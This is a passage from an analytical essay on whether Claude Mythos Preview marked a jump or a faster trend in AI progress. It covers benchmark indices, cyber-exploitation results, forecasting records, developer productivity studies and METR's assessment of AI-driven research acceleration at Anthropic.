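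Gary Marcus raised a different objection in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that Mythos Preview wasn't artificial general intelligence, wasn't even better at biology than the previous model, and was "tuned to particular things". The point about general intelligence doesn't bear directly on the trend, since a model can be far ahead of its predecessors and still fall short of it. The suggestion that the gains were narrow matters more, but the published results don't support a very strong version of it. Mythos Preview raised Claude's score from 75% to 89% on a test of reading figures from biology papers, where human experts score 77%, and from 83% to 93% on a test of finding things on a computer screen. However, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, so outsiders can't tell how far they favour the skills Anthropic trains for.

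### The case that it was just bigger

Mowshowitz himself attributes the jump to the model's size. Mythos Preview is larger than Opus or Sonnet, the classes Anthropic had been releasing, so it gained from size as well as from the usual progress over time. Allowing for both, he doesn't consider the model a break in the trend, though he calls Anthropic's renewed ability to make models bigger "effectively a trend break".

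This fits with Anthropic's account of human research, since somebody had to work out how to train such a large model usefully. If Mowshowitz is right, the jump came from brute-force scaling, but only after a change in method made more scaling worthwhile. Chinchilla and the transformer were similar cases, in which researchers found a better way to use compute. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or the compute it used, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the 5.8 points came from scaling and how much from the change in method.

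Each token from Mythos Preview costs five times as much as one from Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a bigger model, though developers can charge what they like. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% against Opus 4.6's 83.7% and used 4.9 times fewer tokens, so the total cost was about the same.

Opus 4.7 provides better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that it beat its predecessor and OpenAI's and Google's leading models on several key benchmarks, but that Anthropic admitted it didn't match Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, well within the margin of error. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as support for the size explanation, because if Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should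 have benefited too. The argument is good but not conclusive, since the two models came out so close together that some of the new research may have arrived too late for Opus 4.7.

### Cybersecurity

Anthropic made its strongest claim about cybersecurity, where it called Mythos Preview "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Discovery means finding a weakness in a program, and exploitation means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence for a jump is much better for exploitation than for discovery.

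Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

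In June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI compared it with GPT-5.5, which was already available and which some commentators argued was just as good. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap. Still, OpenAI had come close to the early version within weeks, so it wasn't far behind Anthropic.

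The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated computer networks through a long series of steps. On one of these networks, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Anthropic also reports that, in a test by outside testers, an early version became the first frontier model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. These networks had no active defenders and little monitoring. Anthropic concludes that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks by itself. That is a serious ability, but the tests provide little evidence about how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

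In Anthropic's test of attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials. Anthropic reports rates of 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which are later models in a smaller class. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model still did better than the earlier Claude models it was compared with.

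The cybersecurity jump, estimated at seven months of progress, isn't clearly bigger than the general jump of five months, since both estimates have wide intervals. It stands out because it took the model from almost never producing an exploit to usually producing one, which is why a jump of a few months led Anthropic to withhold the model.

### More reported vulnerabilities, and more money to find them

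Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed far more high-severity and critical software vulnerabilities after the announcement. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached around 1,500, which Epoch AI puts at more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the release.

A more capable model may not explain all of this, because the partners also started looking much harder. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. More searching would find more flaws even if the models had not improved. The organisations in the count also aren't a random sample, because Epoch AI chose companies that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software.

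Some evidence suggests that earlier models could have found many of the same bugs. The security company AISLE says that even small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a bug that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program. The case of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, is more convincing. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools.

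Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find any entirely new kinds of bug. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (paid attempts to break into a company's systems) in under three weeks. These companies had privileged access to the model, and some sell security products, so they had reasons to be enthusiastic.

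Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. The model raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected weakness by trying to exploit it. That could matter more in practice than finding extra bugs. A team that receives 100 reports, 90 of them wrong, spends most of its time investigating false alarms. If only 20 are wrong, the same team can fix several times as many real problems, even if the model finds no new kinds of bugs.

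### What later models showed

If Mythos Preview had started a period of faster progress, the next record-setting Claude should have landed further from the earlier trend line. Anthropic released that model nine weeks after Mythos Preview, on 9 June. It is called Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, for everyone else.

Anthropic gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview in the same edition of the index. That is a gain of 2.4 points, and the three possible rates make quite different predictions for those nine weeks:

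| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected gain by 9 June |
|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year, the old line | 2.3 |
| 28.8 points a year, from the lowest slope ratio | 5.0 |
| 67.4 points a year, from the highest slope ratio | 11.6 |

The old pace fits the result almost exactly, and Anthropic also reads it as the old trend "simply shifted up" by one jump. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

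The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. A pace of 28.8 points a year would have put it at 163.9, inside that range, while a pace of 67.4 would have put it at 170.5, far outside. This one result makes the most dramatic reading of the slope ratios very unlikely but does not rule out a smaller speed-up.

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, leaves less room for that. Anthropic gives it a score of 162.1, too close to Mythos 5's score to distinguish the two. If the best Claude score had risen by 28.8 points a year, it would have reached about 167.4 by then, just above the top of Opus 5's interval. Anthropic sees no further change in slope, though it calls the picture "not conclusive".

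Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. The two Opus models before it were on the old line, and Opus 5 was the first of its class to rise above that line. The cybersecurity scores from ExploitBench follow a similar pattern. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards working attacks on 41 recent but already patched vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome.

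| Model, in order of release | Position against the old index line | ExploitBench, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.8 points above | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.0 point above | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | On the line | 5.5 |
| Mythos 5 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview | 10.8 |
| Opus 5 | Above, similarly to the Mythos models | 10.1 |

A rough calculation across different editions of the index puts the Opus class's gain between April and July at nearly 8 points, about twice what the old pace would have added. Size alone can't explain this unless Opus 5 is much larger than earlier Opus models. Anthropic might also have used the Mythos models to help train Opus 5, or applied the research behind them to a smaller model. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so the model's high cybersecurity score probably came from general improvement. That makes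 it less likely that the Mythos models' advantage came only from special training.

These results are best read as a level jump of about five months in Anthropic's own record, followed by progress at about the old rate. Later releases in 2026 haven't clearly overturned that reading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2, from November, as moderately more capable than its predecessor. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 with Opus 5.5, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls the biology results a modest improvement all around. He expects some future model to turn out to be a step change, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's testing for biological risks would catch it in advance.

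## Forecasts and real-world use as tests of a jump

A forecast written down before the results are in fixes what the forecaster expected, so nobody can later overstate or understate how unexpected a result was. Someone who fits a trend line afterward can still choose the dates, the models and the shape of the curve.

But people's expectations can differ from the trend, so a surprise has two parts:

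result − forecast = (result − trend) + (trend − forecast)

Suppose scores on a test stand at 50 and have been rising by 5 points a year. A cautious forecaster predicts 52 for next year, and the result is 55. Her forecast is 3 points too low, but the result is on trend, so there is no jump. If the result were 65, her forecast would be 13 points too low, but only 10 of those points would be a departure from the trend.

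### Scores that beat the forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he compared the forecasts with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
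| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH had been about 7%, and the forecasters hadn't expected anything near 50% until 2025. The result came from Google's Minerva, a very large language model trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. For each problem, Minerva wrote out its working and chose the most common of many answers. This looks like a level jump from a change in method combined with scale. However, MATH was little more than a year old, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare the result with.

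No one had beaten the 2021 record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The forecasters had expected too much of adversarial training and too little of large language models.

In a larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about several AI benchmarks in 2022, then compared their answers with the results in 2025. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts' 8.6% is close to the probability Christiano gave in his losing bet with Yudkowsky. In 2026 the institute again concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

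Forecasters whose predictions are too low year after year have probably missed a trend. Since September 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have stayed close to a straight line, so anyone who extended that line would have seen few surprises. The forecasts from 2022 are harder to judge because progress on the index sped up in 2024, so some of their error may reflect a real change in the rate of progress.

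### Forecasts that were too high

On other measures, forecasters have expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the models manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he adjusted upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, and the forecast in *AI 2027* is over 100 times as long.

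Much of this gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to each task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- or fourfold gap. The rest could be because a program can score METR's tasks, whereas real research tasks are often vague.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This evidence is weaker because it covers only a few months at one company. Staff who trust a model more may also give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

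### One programmer's three turning points

The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that coding agents have changed abruptly three times since November 2025. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself.

Willison's first turning point was the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but he hadn't used it every day because he had to correct it too often. With the new model, its results were usually right the first time. OpenAI's models from the same month improved its own agent, Codex, in much the same way.

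The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison found that if he gave it a goal and the necessary tools, it could solve the problem by "brute force", which here means persistence rather than a larger model. In November he gave two later models of this kind five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and game design. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game that looked convincing but played badly. In contrast, he told Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to make a dull strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

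Willison is describing threshold crossings, since his evidence is that he could hand over work he used to do himself. The public index shows no obvious bend at Opus 4.5 or Fable 5. He is also one expert looking back over a year in which his habits and the software around the models changed. He hasn't decided whether Claude Fable 5.2, which was a few weeks old when he wrote, is a fourth turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

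People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% more productive. The trial tested tools from before Willison's first turning point, and its result fits his memory that they weren't reliable enough. It is still a reason to treat feeling faster as weak evidence that AI helps. Willison's finished work is better evidence, since he published eight releases of two software projects in three weeks with Fable 5.2.

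### More code than finished software

Studies of many developers don't rely on one person's memory. In a study by He and colleagues (2026), pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, so this figure measures how much developers submit, not how useful it is. The average can also rise when people who contribute little stop contributing.

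Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from coding to published software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding was 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times faster while everything else stayed the same would raise output by exactly that 30%:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

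Developers could instead be releasing larger updates, which a count of releases would miss, or writing code that never becomes part of a product. Downloads may also take time to rise.

Some of the extra code isn't good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests.

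Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and one objection is that coding is only part of a researcher's work. If a researcher spends half her time coding, and every piece of code needs as much of her other work as before, even instant coding could only double her output of code. An eightfold rise would mean that much of the new code gets less thought or review, so it may be worth less.

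In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes with AI, and value is how useful the work is to the person, their team or their managers. Someone who needs two charts might use AI to make ten in the time one used to take. They would be working ten times as fast but producing only twice as much useful output. The survey still relies on people's own estimates.

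Adoption across the economy looks more gradual. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. The survey counts any firm that uses AI at all, so it doesn't distinguish a shop that uses it to draft a few emails from a company that uses it for most of its programming. AI companies' revenue reflects more of that difference. Todd argues that fierce competition from open models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to customers, so revenue growth is unlikely to overstate the growth in AI's value.

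### METR's investigation at Anthropic

If AI now speeds up AI research, AI capabilities should be improving faster. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied data on computing, staff numbers, AI use and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

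METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly measured the slope of the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
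| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models. According to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

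Results from public models were consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a one-time jump in April, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that results from unreleased models rule this out. A rough calculation supports him, but less conclusively. The later pace on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15. A 5.8-point jump halfway through the year, with no other change, would give a ratio of about 1.4 if the pace is measured from start to finish, or 1.6 if it is measured by fitting a line through the whole year. Both are below 1.9, but 1.6 is within METR's interval.

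A level jump and a rate change can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. That rate change would be smaller than METR's headline figure.

Recorded forecasts make the speed-up harder to dismiss, because forecasters who knew the earlier trend still expected less than METR measured. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gave a best guess that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but allowed that AI might become useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies.

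### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and it doesn't yet do much of the research independently.

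Naam reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding on compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But it makes the 80% figure look uncertain, as METR itself says it is.

Employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts their average productivity at about 12 times normal with the best internal model, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5. METR treated these figures as very weak evidence. They came from quick Slack polls, and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

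METR thinks its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if growth has increased further in recent months, or if the index understates gains in real use. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from weighing these possibilities properly.

Anthropic's public conclusion was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor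 of 1.97.

The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety rules is roughly a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

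In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. When the company released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it still didn't count the threshold as crossed, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

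### Why use can change suddenly, or hardly at all

People start using AI for a task when it saves them money or effort. Suppose someone tries an AI agent first, checks its work, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The agent is worth trying if:

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < success rate × cost of doing it by hand

If a task costs 100 by hand, an agent's attempt costs 15 and checking costs 35, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save money. An ordinary ten-point gain, from 45% to 55%, can therefore take someone from never using an agent to always using one. Many people will switch at about the same time if they face similar costs, but use will rise slowly if their costs differ widely.

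Cheaper models can cross the threshold without being more capable. If the attempt costs 5 instead of 15, a success rate just over 40% is enough. METR has introduced a measure, the expenditure horizon, to estimate when agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder notes that efficiency improvements would directly affect this measure, and reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

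A more reliable agent gets more work right and also needs less checking. If someone trusts it enough to check only one result in five, the average checking cost per result falls from 35 to 7. Reliability matters even more on long tasks, because small gains in accuracy at each step compound. But mistakes that get past the checks also do harm. A boring game costs its maker little, while a payroll error can leave people unpaid, so a company may hand over game design years before payroll.

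A real jump can also go unnoticed when few people can use the model. In the spring of 2026, only selected partners had Mythos Preview, so a survey of ordinary users couldn't have detected what it could do. The public got Fable 5 in June, but Willison recalls that US export controls effectively banned it three days later, until 1 July. The rise in reported software vulnerabilities did show an effect among partners, but they were also searching harder.

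Reorganising work can take much longer. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power. Many first used electric motors to drive the shafts and belts built for steam engines. The larger gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factories to suit.
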